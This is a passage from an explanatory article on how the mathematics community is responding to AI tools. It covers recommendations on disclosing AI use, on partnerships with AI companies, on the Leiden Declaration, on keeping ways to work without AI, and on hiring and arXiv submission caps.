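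Guo's advice on disclosure suggests a sensible compromise. Authors would describe what AI tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without advertising a particular product. The byline could then name only people who take responsibility for the paper. Most of the October manuscripts wouldn't yet qualify as ordinary papers under this rule, but they could go into the repositories for AI-generated results that the summit's participants also support.

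### AI companies, and work without AI

The summit's participants recommend sustained partnerships between universities, industry and government, guided by mathematicians and with priority given to trainees. They also suggest joint appointments, flexible leave and internships. The recommendation fits well with Khan's view, since he doesn't mind where a result comes from. It partly fits Wood's view, because human understanding is one of the stated aims. It fits Schlank's view less well, because it doesn't itself require companies to share their models or methods.

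The Leiden Declaration is closer to Schlank's position. It calls for public research laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and for mathematicians who work with companies to be free to speak openly about them. In March, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026) had also recommended infrastructure built around academic needs. The declaration also opposes using authors' material as training data without their consent, which is almost exactly what Riva demands.

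Another of the summit's recommendations is to preserve ways to contribute without AI tools. This suits Riva, who avoids AI in research, and Szachniewicz, who would rather talk to colleagues. DeMarco's "community of explorers" would also be easier to preserve if people could join it without an AI subscription. But these contributions may not lead to jobs. In Pal and Park's model, medium-potential applicants who study deeply publish few papers, so they find work only if departments will hire people with short publication lists.

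### What departments have done

The participants say departments could act on some of their hiring suggestions immediately and encourage them to start with those. They can't require any department, including Harvard's, to act. Departments also seldom publish their hiring rubrics, so outsiders might not notice if one changed.

Florida State University's response has included a public discussion. Its *AI and mathematical research* lists a talk by Gigliola Staffilani of MIT on the report from the September summit, which she attended. arXiv has gone further and now limits each person to two submissions a month. Pal and Park think such caps could reduce the weight of publication counts, but arXiv announced its limit three weeks before the October summit. Many American departments collect job applications in the autumn, so most candidates probably wouldn't see new application requirements before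 autumn 2027.
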